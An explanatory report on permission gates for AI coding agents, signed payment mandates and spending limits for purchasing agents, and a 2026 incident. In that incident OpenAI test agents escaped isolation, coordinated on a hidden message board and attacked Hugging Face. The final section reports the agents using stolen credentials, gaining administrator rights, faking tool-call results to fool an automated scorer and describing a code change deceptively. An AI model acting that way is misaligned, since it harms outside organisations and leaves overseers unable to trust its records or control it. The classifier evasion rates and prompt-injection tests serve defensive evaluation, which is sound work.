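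OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more heavily on its sandbox. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Shall We Approve?* that Codex blocks network access by default and that its automatic reviewer judges only requests to go outside the workspace. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic first described it, the classifier also checks shell commands that affect only the project. Codex needs fewer reviews, but its reviewer would not examine a command that destroyed the project's own files. That may be acceptable if the developer can restore the files from version control, but it is much riskier if the folder holds live data.

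### A model in the user's place

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from early 2026, describes three tiers of actions. In the first, Claude Code automatically allows reading, searching and anything covered by the user's narrower allow rules, but it sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. In the second, it allows edits to files in the project, because the user can review these through version control. In the third, it sends everything else to the classifier.

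The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic left out the explanations to stop the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, roughly as Kerviel did with the staff who questioned him. Leaving out tool results also keeps hostile instructions in a web page or file away from the classifier. But without those results, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up or made up the number of a job it is trying to cancel.

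In one of Anthropic's examples, which closely resembles the PocketOS accident, an agent gets an authentication error and starts searching configuration files for other tokens. The agent should be blocked because those tokens may belong to a different task.

When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which is supposed to find a safer approach. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, control goes back to the user. If a classifier running on Anthropic's server returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, according to Anthropic.

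Anthropic measured both kinds of error on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Wrong refusals | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Wrong approvals | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Wrong approvals | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure matters most for ordinary use, but it represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something earlier in the session as the user's consent. Anthropic says auto mode is substantially better for people who had turned prompts off, but arguably worse for those who read every prompt carefully.

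### How often people catch a dangerous command

Few people seem to read permission prompts carefully. Users accept 93% of them according to an early Anthropic post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither post gives a sample size. A high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would accept 98% of prompts if 98% were for harmless actions.

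Anthropic's better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier allowed only six of the commands that testers refused.

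The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own company's systems, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. Clearly dangerous commands should also be easier for a classifier to judge than the ambiguous ones among the 52 real actions. But the gap is probably too large for either problem to explain fully.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent caused harm as serious as deleting rows from a production database, without an explicit request from the user, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because Anthropic didn't assign people to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

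### A thousand actions

Suppose an agent proposes $N = 1{,}000$ actions, of which $u = 10$ are unwanted. If a gate wrongly approves a share $m$ of unwanted actions and wrongly refuses a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{unwanted actions stopped} = u(1-m), \qquad \text{harmless actions refused} = (N-u)f$$

For Anthropic's classifier, $m = 0.17$ and $f = 0.004$, which gives 8.3 unwanted actions stopped and about 4 harmless ones refused.

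*Aegis OS* (2026) simulated 50 coding sessions with 1,500 tool calls in total. Asking for approval before every change produced 860 prompts, or 57.3% of the calls. For manual approval, the table uses that rate to estimate the number of prompts. It assumes that all ten unwanted actions trigger a prompt when there is no sandbox, and uses the testers' 13.6% as the chance that a person refuses each one.

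| Gate | Unwanted actions stopped, of 10 | Harmless actions refused, of 990 | Prompts to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A prompt before every change | 1.4 | No figure | 573 |
| The same, with 84% fewer prompts because of a sandbox | No figure | No figure | 92 |
| Classifier, both stages | 8.3 | 4 | Usually none |

*Aegis OS* assumes that each prompt takes five seconds, so the 573 prompts would take about 48 minutes. The sandbox row has a gap because Anthropic has not published what share of unwanted actions its sandbox stops. The classifier would refuse about 12 actions in total. The user is brought in after 20 refusals in total or three in a row, so here it would happen only if three came in a row.

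The first stage alone would stop 9.3 unwanted actions and refuse 84 harmless ones. Adding the second stage lets through about one more unwanted action but wrongly refuses 80 fewer harmless ones. That tradeoff makes sense if the worst outcome is losing an afternoon's work, but not if the agent can reach the company's only copy of its customer data.

The balance also depends on how rare unwanted actions are. If only one action in a thousand were unwanted, instead of ten, the classifier would still refuse about four harmless actions, so most of its refusals would be mistakes.

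### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic supplied all the classifier's figures in that calculation. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) describe *Measuring the Permission Gate* as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests to clean up code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete old files. Each request had a clear aim, but many left the exact target vague, and the researchers fixed in advance which targets the user had authorised.

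The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model labelled each one safe or unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (19.8%). It allows project edits without running the classifier, and these made up 93 of the 253 actions. Even on the other 160, the classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

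At the overall rates, auto mode would stop 1.9 unwanted actions and refuse 196 harmless ones in the thousand-action example. The agent would reach its twentieth refusal after about a hundred actions, and the prompts would return. Ji and colleagues stress that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together. Ordinary work contains fewer such cases, but requests like "clean up my old branches" are common, and the test suggests that auto mode handled them poorly in April 2026.

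Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks before and after the changes, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection, in which hostile instructions hidden in outside material redirect an agent. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. In Codex, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review mode and 19.03% with full access. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards, so the comparison may be out of date.

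We can learn little about Claude Code's gate from this result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models even with the permission checks bypassed. Attacks succeeded much more often against Codex without its reviewer, and adding the reviewer cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because ten runs of the same scenario are not independent tests. If each scenario counts once, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem but wants more independent confirmation.

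### Policies and minimal permissions

A classifier decides case by case and can be hard to predict. Zhou and Zhang survey two research systems that try to make more of these decisions in advance. One of them, Progent, checks each tool call and its arguments against a written policy, and requires approval before the policy can expand. For the manager's report, a policy could permit the mail tool only when the recipient is Alice. This check is predictable, but the policy has to describe correctly what each tool does.

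MiniScope applies least privilege by selecting permissions that cover the agent's plan. It also keeps reusable credentials away from the agent, as a proxy can. PocketOS's agent could not have picked up a token that only an intermediary held. But MiniScope can't choose a permission narrower than the service offers, so the problem with `files:read` would remain.

In both systems, overly tight restrictions will make legitimate tasks fail or send the user more approval requests. Wu and colleagues measured this kind of drawback in CARE, another system, which checks commands against fixed rules and refers unclear cases to a language model. They used 682 tasks from SABER, a set of reasonable-looking programming requests in which the obvious approach would do harm.

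Without any approval step, the agent caused harm in 19.7% of the tasks and completed 57.4% safely. With CARE, it caused harm in 15.0% and completed 47.9% safely. CARE thus prevented about five harmful outcomes per hundred tasks, but it also reduced safe completions by nine to ten. The agent declined or paused to ask about some of the tasks it no longer completed, and a user could still get those done. Wu and colleagues ran each task once per system, so small differences between systems may be due to chance.

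### Can approval avoid becoming automatic?

The main objection to permission prompts is the consent fatigue that NIST warned about, and Anthropic's experiment found signs of it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even before they had much time to get tired, they missed more than four in five. Habits from earlier work and commands that the testers didn't understand may each explain part of that.

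The obvious remedy is fewer prompts. As a rough calculation, suppose people catch 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts of a session and 5% after that. If the dangerous commands are spread evenly, a session with 573 prompts gives an average of

$$\frac{50 \times 17\% + 523 \times 5\%}{573} \approx 6\%$$

The same calculation for 92 prompts gives about 12%. Removing five-sixths of the prompts doubles the catch rate, which is worthwhile, but people would still approve most of the dangerous commands shown to them. Developers can also avoid prompts by bypassing permission checks, and Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started this way. Even a flawed classifier is an improvement on bypassing the checks.

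When there are fewer prompts, they are better kept for the actions that matter most. In auto mode, an ask rule still forces a prompt, so a company can require a person's approval for production releases and leave the rest to the classifier. Nobody seems to have measured whether people read such prompts more carefully.

Clearer descriptions of consequences might help people who read a prompt but don't understand it. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan is easier to judge than a line of shell code, though many people probably reject plans because they want a different design rather than because they see a danger.

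Descriptions such as "Run the test suite" can mislead because the agent writes them, and an agent that is mistaken about a command will describe it wrongly. Anthropic removes these descriptions before the classifier sees the command, but the user still reads them.

Wu and colleagues get around this by observing what a command does. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command there with the network disabled, and gives a separate model a short report of what changed. That model either keeps the result or restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason. For example, a command to clear out old build files may remove only those files in one project but remove the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. The report would show the missing source code, even though the text of the command is the same in both projects.

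They tested this on 102 tasks in which a program did hidden damage and 102 otherwise identical tasks in which it was harmless. When the approving model had only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. When it was also given predicted effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. With observed effects, harm was 7.8%, and the model blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks. On SABER, Caper reduced harm from 19.7% to 6.7%, but it also reduced safe completions from 57.4% to 48.6%.

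Wu and colleagues also ran Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier. On SABER, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On the hidden-damage tasks it fell much further, from 62.7% to 6.9%. They used the same non-Anthropic models both times, which makes the comparison between the two designs fair, but the results don't show how well the classifier that Anthropic's customers use performs. A language model acted as the approver in every test, and human approvers might pay no more attention to a good report than they do to a command.

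A missed prompt does less harm when the action can be reversed, and Railway now has a 48-hour delay for deleted volumes. But someone still has to notice the damage and undo it. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it reverse them. On the hidden-damage tasks, the agent reversed something in 66 of 102 runs, but 35.3% of all runs still ended in harm. Caper did better, partly because a separate model made the decision before the changes became permanent.

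Undoing an agent's changes doesn't help once information has left the machine. On SABER, YoloFS ended with slightly more harm than no approval, 21.2% against 19.7%. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a credential after the agent has sent it. Caper avoids this by disabling the network, so it can't safely test a command that has to change something on another company's server. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

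## Payments made by agents: signed mandates and combined spending limits

A payment is harder to undo than most changes a coding agent makes to files, because the money goes to someone else. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets out how an agent can show that its user authorised a purchase. Google announced AP2 in September 2025, released version 0.2 in April 2026, and has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* takes the view that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

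### From an instruction to a signed mandate

Suppose the manager asks her assistant to buy a conference microphone for no more than $200, then goes into a meeting. AP2 would express her instruction as two mandates, which are signed statements of what the assistant may do. The checkout mandate is for the shop and covers what the assistant may buy. The payment mandate is for the payment companies and covers what the assistant may pay. A mandate is open while it contains only conditions, and closed once it refers to a particular purchase.

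AP2's *Flow Examples* gives the sequence for a user who is absent:

1. The assistant drafts two open mandates. The payment mandate might name one shop and a maximum of $200. It also contains the assistant's public key, so that only the assistant can use it.
2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen run by ordinary software with no language model behind it, shows the drafts to the manager. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs them.
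3. The assistant fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout that fixes the items and the price, here $199.
4. The assistant writes two closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds the manager's card, checks the open and closed payment mandates and issues a payment token.
6. The shop checks the checkout mandates against the basket and the manager's conditions. Its payment processor then checks the payment mandates and takes the money.
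7. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt.

If the manager stays, she approves the closed mandates herself. A shop that can't tell whether the purchase meets her conditions can also return an error that brings her back to decide. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all these checks to run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses a language model to answer messages.

A hash, the kind of fingerprint that PKCE uses, ties the mandates to one purchase. If $K$ is the shop's signed checkout and $H$ is the hash function, both closed mandates contain

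$$h = H(K)$$

If someone raises the price to $299 after the assistant has signed, the hash of the new checkout won't match the signed one, and the shop has to refuse it. Each closed mandate also contains a hash of the open mandate behind it, so an attacker can't pair it with an open mandate that has looser conditions.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* specifies a payment receipt with the result, the time, a payment number and the hash of the closed mandate. The processor signs the receipt and sends copies to the assistant and the credential provider. The credential provider's copy is useful for reconciliation because the company can get it without relying on the assistant.

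### How this differs from a stored card number

Under AP2, the credential provider releases a token only after checking a closed payment mandate, and the token works only for the purchase covered by that mandate. If the manager had instead given the assistant her card number, the assistant or anyone who copied the number could have used it at almost any shop, up to the card's limit. The shop's record would have shown her card but not what she had asked for.

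This protection depends partly on different organisations making the checks, but AP2 lets one company fill several or all of the roles. If the assistant's provider also stores the card and runs the approval screen, much of the segregation of duties is lost.

Two other protocols address different parts of the problem. The Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises how an agent checks out, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to shops (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026, *Provable Authority*). A shop that knows which agent is calling still needs evidence of what the user agreed to buy, which AP2's mandates are meant to supply.

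### Forty agents with $500 each

Suppose a company runs forty purchasing agents and gives each a mandate with a budget of $500. Together they can commit

$$40 \times \$500 = \$20{,}000$$

without failing a single check. If the finance department had only $5,000 in mind for the month, no individual mandate would reveal the problem.

AP2's budget condition adds up only the payments made under one open mandate, so forty mandates have forty separate totals. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, states that the budget in a token is a ceiling for that token, not a running balance, and that the software running the agents has to control total spending.

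A combined limit $B$ needs a different check. If agent $i$ has spent $s_i$ and has a further $r_i$ reserved for payments in progress, a new payment $x$ should pass only if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{40}(s_i + r_i) + x \le B$$

This check has to happen at a point that all forty agents' payments pass through. If the agents use three wallets, each wallet records only part of the total. Dakota, a payments provider, documents caps for each payee and a cap for the whole agent, and warns that software reading only the payee caps "would schedule straight through the agent's overall limit". It also counts payments that are scheduled but not yet made. A company with forty agents needs another cap on their combined spending. The crudest way to set one is to have all forty pay from one account that holds only $5,000 and has no overdraft, although one busy agent could then spend the whole balance.

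AP2 expresses payment amounts in whole cents, but it doesn't specify a unit for its budget condition, and its example budget is 1000.00. A verifier that interpreted a budget of 50,000 cents as 50,000 dollars would allow a hundred times the intended spending.

Budgets can also grow when one agent delegates to another. When an agent hands over part of its budget, *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, subtracts that amount from the agent's own allowance. But version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent that handed over minus $100 would have increased its own allowance by $100. The next version fixed this. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 budget overruns by agents, uses the Rust programming language to reject any program that tries to spend the same budget twice. Code that can create new budgets can still get around this restriction.

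### Two requests against the same balance

Even a correct combined limit can fail if two requests arrive together. Blackburn and colleagues give the example of two $4,000 payments when $5,000 of the month's budget remains.

| Step | Check the balance, then pay | Reserve the amount, then pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request A finds $5,000 and passes | Request A finds $5,000, passes and reserves $4,000 |
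| 2 | Request B finds $5,000 and passes | Request B finds $1,000 and fails |
| 3 | A pays $4,000 | A pays $4,000 and the reservation becomes a debit |
| 4 | B pays $4,000 | No payment |
| Total spent | $8,000 | $4,000 |

In the first version, the record may also be wrong. If each request reads the remaining limit as $5,000, subtracts $4,000 and saves the result, the system will show $1,000 remaining when the company has overspent by $3,000. Only a comparison with the bank's records would reveal the error, even though nobody falsified anything.

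The reservation prevents overspending only if the check and the reservation happen as one step. *AESP* (2026), another proposed payment protocol, specifies that its software processes no other request between the two. AP2's budget rule has the verifier add each amount to the running total after approving it, but doesn't require the check and the addition to be a single step, so a developer could follow the rule and still build a system that allows overspending.

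A reservation also has to stay in place if the connection is lost. If the assistant sends a payment and gets no reply, the payment may or may not have gone through. Releasing the $4,000 at that point would let another agent spend it again. *AESP* therefore keeps the reservation once a signed payment has left the signing software. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), the system returns the money to the budget only after verifying that the payment had no effect. An unresolved payment could then block legitimate purchases for days, but that is usually better than paying twice.

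### Payments within the limit to the wrong people

A spending limit doesn't control who receives the money. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a payer who approves four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, names an alternative recipient for each, and allows at most one substitution. The payer then decides to replace the recipient of the 12 units, but the payments fall due before the payment service can verify that decision. A hijacked agent holds valid authority for all eight possible payments.

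One control caps the total that can go to alternative recipients. The cap must be at least 12 units, or the payer's real plan would fail. With a cap of 12, the agent can still send 12 units to the old recipient and the three payouts of 4 to their alternative recipients, so all 24 units go to the wrong people. Limiting the agent to one substitution reduces the worst case to 16 units. Zheng and colleagues prove that no control can reduce it further without blocking a plan the payer approved, unless the service can learn which plan is current.

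The count limit reduced the worst-case loss compared with the cap by about 10% to 17% in larger simulated batches and by 2.69% in a set of 760 simpler cases. Waiting for the payer to confirm the plan would remove the risk entirely, so a company should do that for any payout that can wait.

### Making each mandate work only once

An attacker might also present the same mandate twice. AP2 forbids a shopping agent from using an open mandate for a second purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first, unless the mandate allows repeat purchases. The payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to, so preventing reuse depends largely on the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having ordinary code control the agent's signing key and check each closed mandate before signing it. This protects against a misled language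 model, but not against an intruder who controls that code.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, put the control on the receiving side. They work at eBay and studied AP2 before version 0.2. Every request would pass through a verifier that adds two checks to the usual ones on signature and expiry. The first compares a hash in the signed mandate with one that the verifier computes from the actual request:

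$$h_{\text{ctx}} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{task} \parallel \text{agent} \parallel \text{merchant} \parallel \text{scope})$$

where $\parallel$ means joining the items together. This stops someone from taking a mandate for one shop to another. The second check uses a nonce, a number that works only once. The verifier looks the nonce up and records it in a single step, so two simultaneous copies can't both pass.

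Lan and colleagues simulated three kinds of attack against a mock merchant: repeating a request, using a mandate in a different context, and redirecting a request. A verifier that checked only signature and expiry stopped none of them, while their own verifier stopped all of them without rejecting any valid request. This difference was almost guaranteed, because the weaker verifier lacked the checks needed to stop these attacks. The more informative result is that neither new check was enough alone. The nonce stopped only repeated requests, and the context hash stopped only the other two attacks. Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 requests a second, most of it spent checking signatures.

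The design assumes that nobody has compromised the verifier or the signing keys, that the verifier's storage gives consistent answers to simultaneous requests, and that clocks agree. The verifier rejects mandates more than 60 seconds old and deletes each nonce after 60 seconds. Lan and colleagues suggest tolerating a five-second difference between clocks. But unless the verifier also keeps nonces for longer, a mandate used immediately could work again 60 to 65 seconds later.

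Honest agents repeat requests too, usually because a connection has dropped. *APEX* (2026) accepts a retry that carries the same key as the original but doesn't pay twice. Making mandates single-use doesn't limit how much agents can spend in total, because forty agents, each with a new mandate, would pass all of these checks.

Blackburn and colleagues, executives of the identity and payment services vendor ChainIT, propose a broader set of controls. In their example, a finance director lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. Ten conditions must hold before any payment. Among them, the agent must be the registered one, the company's current records must still give it this authority, the system must have reserved the money, and anyone whose approval is required must have given it. The system then issues a credential that works once, for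 that exact payment, and expires within seconds or minutes.

The payment service recomputes a hash from the instruction it is about to send and compares it with the hash of the approved instruction. If a fraudster has changed a supplier's bank account since the approval, the hashes differ and the service stops the payment. The service also checks the agent's authority at the time of payment, so it can detect that the company withdrew that authority earlier the same day, provided its copy of the record is recent enough.

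Blackburn and colleagues report no tests. Their design assumes that ChainIT's own infrastructure is secure and its information sources are accurate. It also needs a gate in front of every payment service, because banks don't generally accept such credentials. An agent that found another route to the account, as PocketOS's agent did at Railway, would bypass the gate. Blackburn and colleagues also acknowledge that their protocol can't protect an authorised person who is deceived about an invoice.

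### What a mandate proves in a dispute

If the manager dislikes the microphone and disputes the charge, an investigator can collect both mandates and both receipts, recompute the hashes, and confirm that they all refer to the same purchase. That would be good evidence that the shop offered this microphone at $199, that someone with the assistant's key accepted, that the purchase met the signed conditions, and that the processor reported success.

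It is less certain that the manager approved the conditions. AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign for the user with its own key. The signature then proves only that the provider reported her approval. If her complaint is against the provider, this is the provider's own record, so the investigator should look for other evidence, such as a log on her phone.

A signature also doesn't show that the user understood what she was approving. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent must repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user confirms. The price is easy to check, but "close" has to be turned into something definite, such as a list of seating areas. If the agent chose the wrong areas and the user approved them without noticing, the signed mandate would still record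 those areas as what she wanted.

An attacker can also act before anyone signs. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to AP2, rated eight as high risk in at least one way of deploying it, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a test system they built. They conclude that valid signatures don't guarantee that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent read beforehand. For example, a false product description could lead the assistant to choose a worthless $199 microphone, and every hash would still match. AP2 relies on the conditions to limit the damage. Like a narrow token, they work well only when the user can specify the purchase closely.

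AP2 also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the evidence or who bears the loss. Shops and payment companies see only the conditions they need to check, so the company should keep the complete mandates itself. It should keep them in their original encoded form because an investigator can't reproduce the hashes from a retyped copy.

### Use so far

Little is publicly known about AP2 in real use. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment to examine in 2026. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes sample agents that people can try, but these only simulate the payment providers. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for shopping through agents, mandates are an optional extension that applies only when both the business and the agent's platform support it, so a purchase through that protocol may not produce a mandate. How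 banks and card networks will treat mandates in real disputes is still unknown.

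## OpenAI's agents on outside systems in 2026: what the records showed

A shop can check AP2's mandates before it accepts an agent's payment. The organisations whose systems OpenAI's agents entered in 2026, during OpenAI's own training runs and tests, had nothing comparable to check because they had never agreed to deal with these agents. To work out who had done what, investigators had to compare records that OpenAI, the affected organisations and several bystanders had each kept for their own purposes.

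The two best-documented cases are the 11 to 13 July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the 18 June breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only while reviewing old training runs after the Hugging Face attack.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found they had the same incident

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, which let it build a timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It recognised the work of an automated agent system, but it did not know which model was behind the attack and named no operator.

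The attackers were hard to identify because they worked through a computing sandbox that a customer of another company had rented, and they used credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed on the internet. Those credentials identified their owners rather than the attackers, just as the manager's account identified the manager when the assistant used it.

The figure of 17,000 events may also overstate how much Hugging Face's own logs recorded. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline in which the company says it reconstructed about 17,600 actions, mainly from logs that the agents had left on the outside sandbox. The company retrieved those logs while it was fighting off the intrusion, then matched them with its own. The two counts probably cover much the same material.

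OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on a research system, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files that agents had stored in an account at a third company. They contacted Hugging Face so it could replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

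Hugging Face then reported that it had found the same third-party account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation. Its evidence therefore included a clue pointing to OpenAI, but OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face noticed it or whether an outsider would have recognised the server name.

The two companies reconciled their independent records largely by chance, and they could do so because both had exact copies of the same credentials. General descriptions of the attack would have been much harder to match. Hugging Face's announcement had been public for four days, and OpenAI had not identified its own agents from it. Organisations investigating an unexplained intrusion would benefit from exchanging account names, server names and fingerprints of stolen credentials early.

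### Reconstructing the work of 1,200 agents

OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, spend six days at its offices examining part of its evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through an internal store of software packages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

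The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions, the results it received and the reasoning it wrote. With both sources, the investigators could answer questions that they could not have answered from Hugging Face's evidence.

| Question | Hugging Face's evidence | OpenAI's evidence |
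|---|---|---|
| What did the attackers do on Hugging Face's systems? | A detailed timeline | The agents' commands and the results they received |
| Who ran them? | Unknown on 16 July | OpenAI, once it had made the connection |
| How many agents were there? | A "swarm" of short-lived sandboxes | About 700 |
| What were their instructions? | Inferred later | The original test instructions |
| Why did they attack? | Inferred: to steal the test's solutions | Written reasoning, mostly about how the test was scored |

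The accounts in the last row differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted the solutions, and OpenAI's report also says they were looking for answers. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many already believed their tasks were impossible and hoped to fake a pass. METR's evidence is better because the agents wrote this reasoning before and during the attack, whereas PocketOS's agent wrote its apology afterwards. Hugging Face could see only which files the agents targeted, and both motives would have led to many of the same files.

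It was harder to attribute an act to one of the 1,200 agents than to attribute the attack to OpenAI. In May and June, many agents shared a single credential for the package store, so investigators could not have told them apart by the credential alone. OpenAI stopped giving it to new runs in early July. The investigators mostly traced each message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The agents also chose their own names, which caused confusion. Until their third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project. It was the name of an agent, which had taken it from the agent that started the message board.

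PHASEONE also assigned hundreds of tasks. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, the agent had at some point received work from PHASEONE, directly or through others. An auditor who traced these assignments back would reach another agent, which had no authority over Hugging Face's systems and so could not delegate any, even though the records resemble a chain of delegation.

### The gaps METR admits

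METR checked its two sources against each other by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can't establish much more than that. If agents outside the transcripts had written 3% of the messages, the sample would still include none of those messages about one time in twenty.

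Most of the transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had wiped recent entries. METR thinks it still had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

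At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls the agent had faked, so the transcript showed one command when another had run. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead. The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. But METR's search missed at least one fake investigators already knew about, and more careful fakes would be harder to find.

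OpenAI's report states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate these records affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The report may describe different attempts, or OpenAI's monitors may use a different record. METR's report does not address the discrepancy because METR had not read OpenAI's report before publishing.

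OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, so the agents could have deleted or edited messages before then. METR thinks this is unlikely, because the attempts it saw to do so had failed and the agents had little reason to try, but it had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

Three people could not read all this material in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. METR warns that the analysis contained errors, tended to adopt the attackers' point of view and might have been dishonest. For example, one attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking but inaccurate description. The analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second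 analysing agent suggested that the first had been too harsh, because the attacker had approval from other agents on the message board.

Hugging Face had analyzed the attack data with GLM-5.2, a model from a different developer, because the commercial models it tried first had refused to process the data. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The refusals were a nuisance, but they meant that the model used for the analysis had no connection to the attackers.

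OpenAI also decided which questions and dates METR could examine, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the review to 7 to 13 July. METR says the period began on 26 June, but that nearly all its transcripts were from 7 July onwards. Either way, the earlier alerts and OpenAI's response to them were outside the review's scope.

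### Alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's monitoring had detected problems several times before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, one day after agents first gained administrator rights over the package store. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to agents passing messages, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

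On 5 July another alert followed an outage of the same system. This time the staff found clear evidence of an administrator-level break-in. They took the system offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weak points they had found. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the messages that led to the Hugging Face attack began the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders of its incident response did not appreciate how much the communication between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

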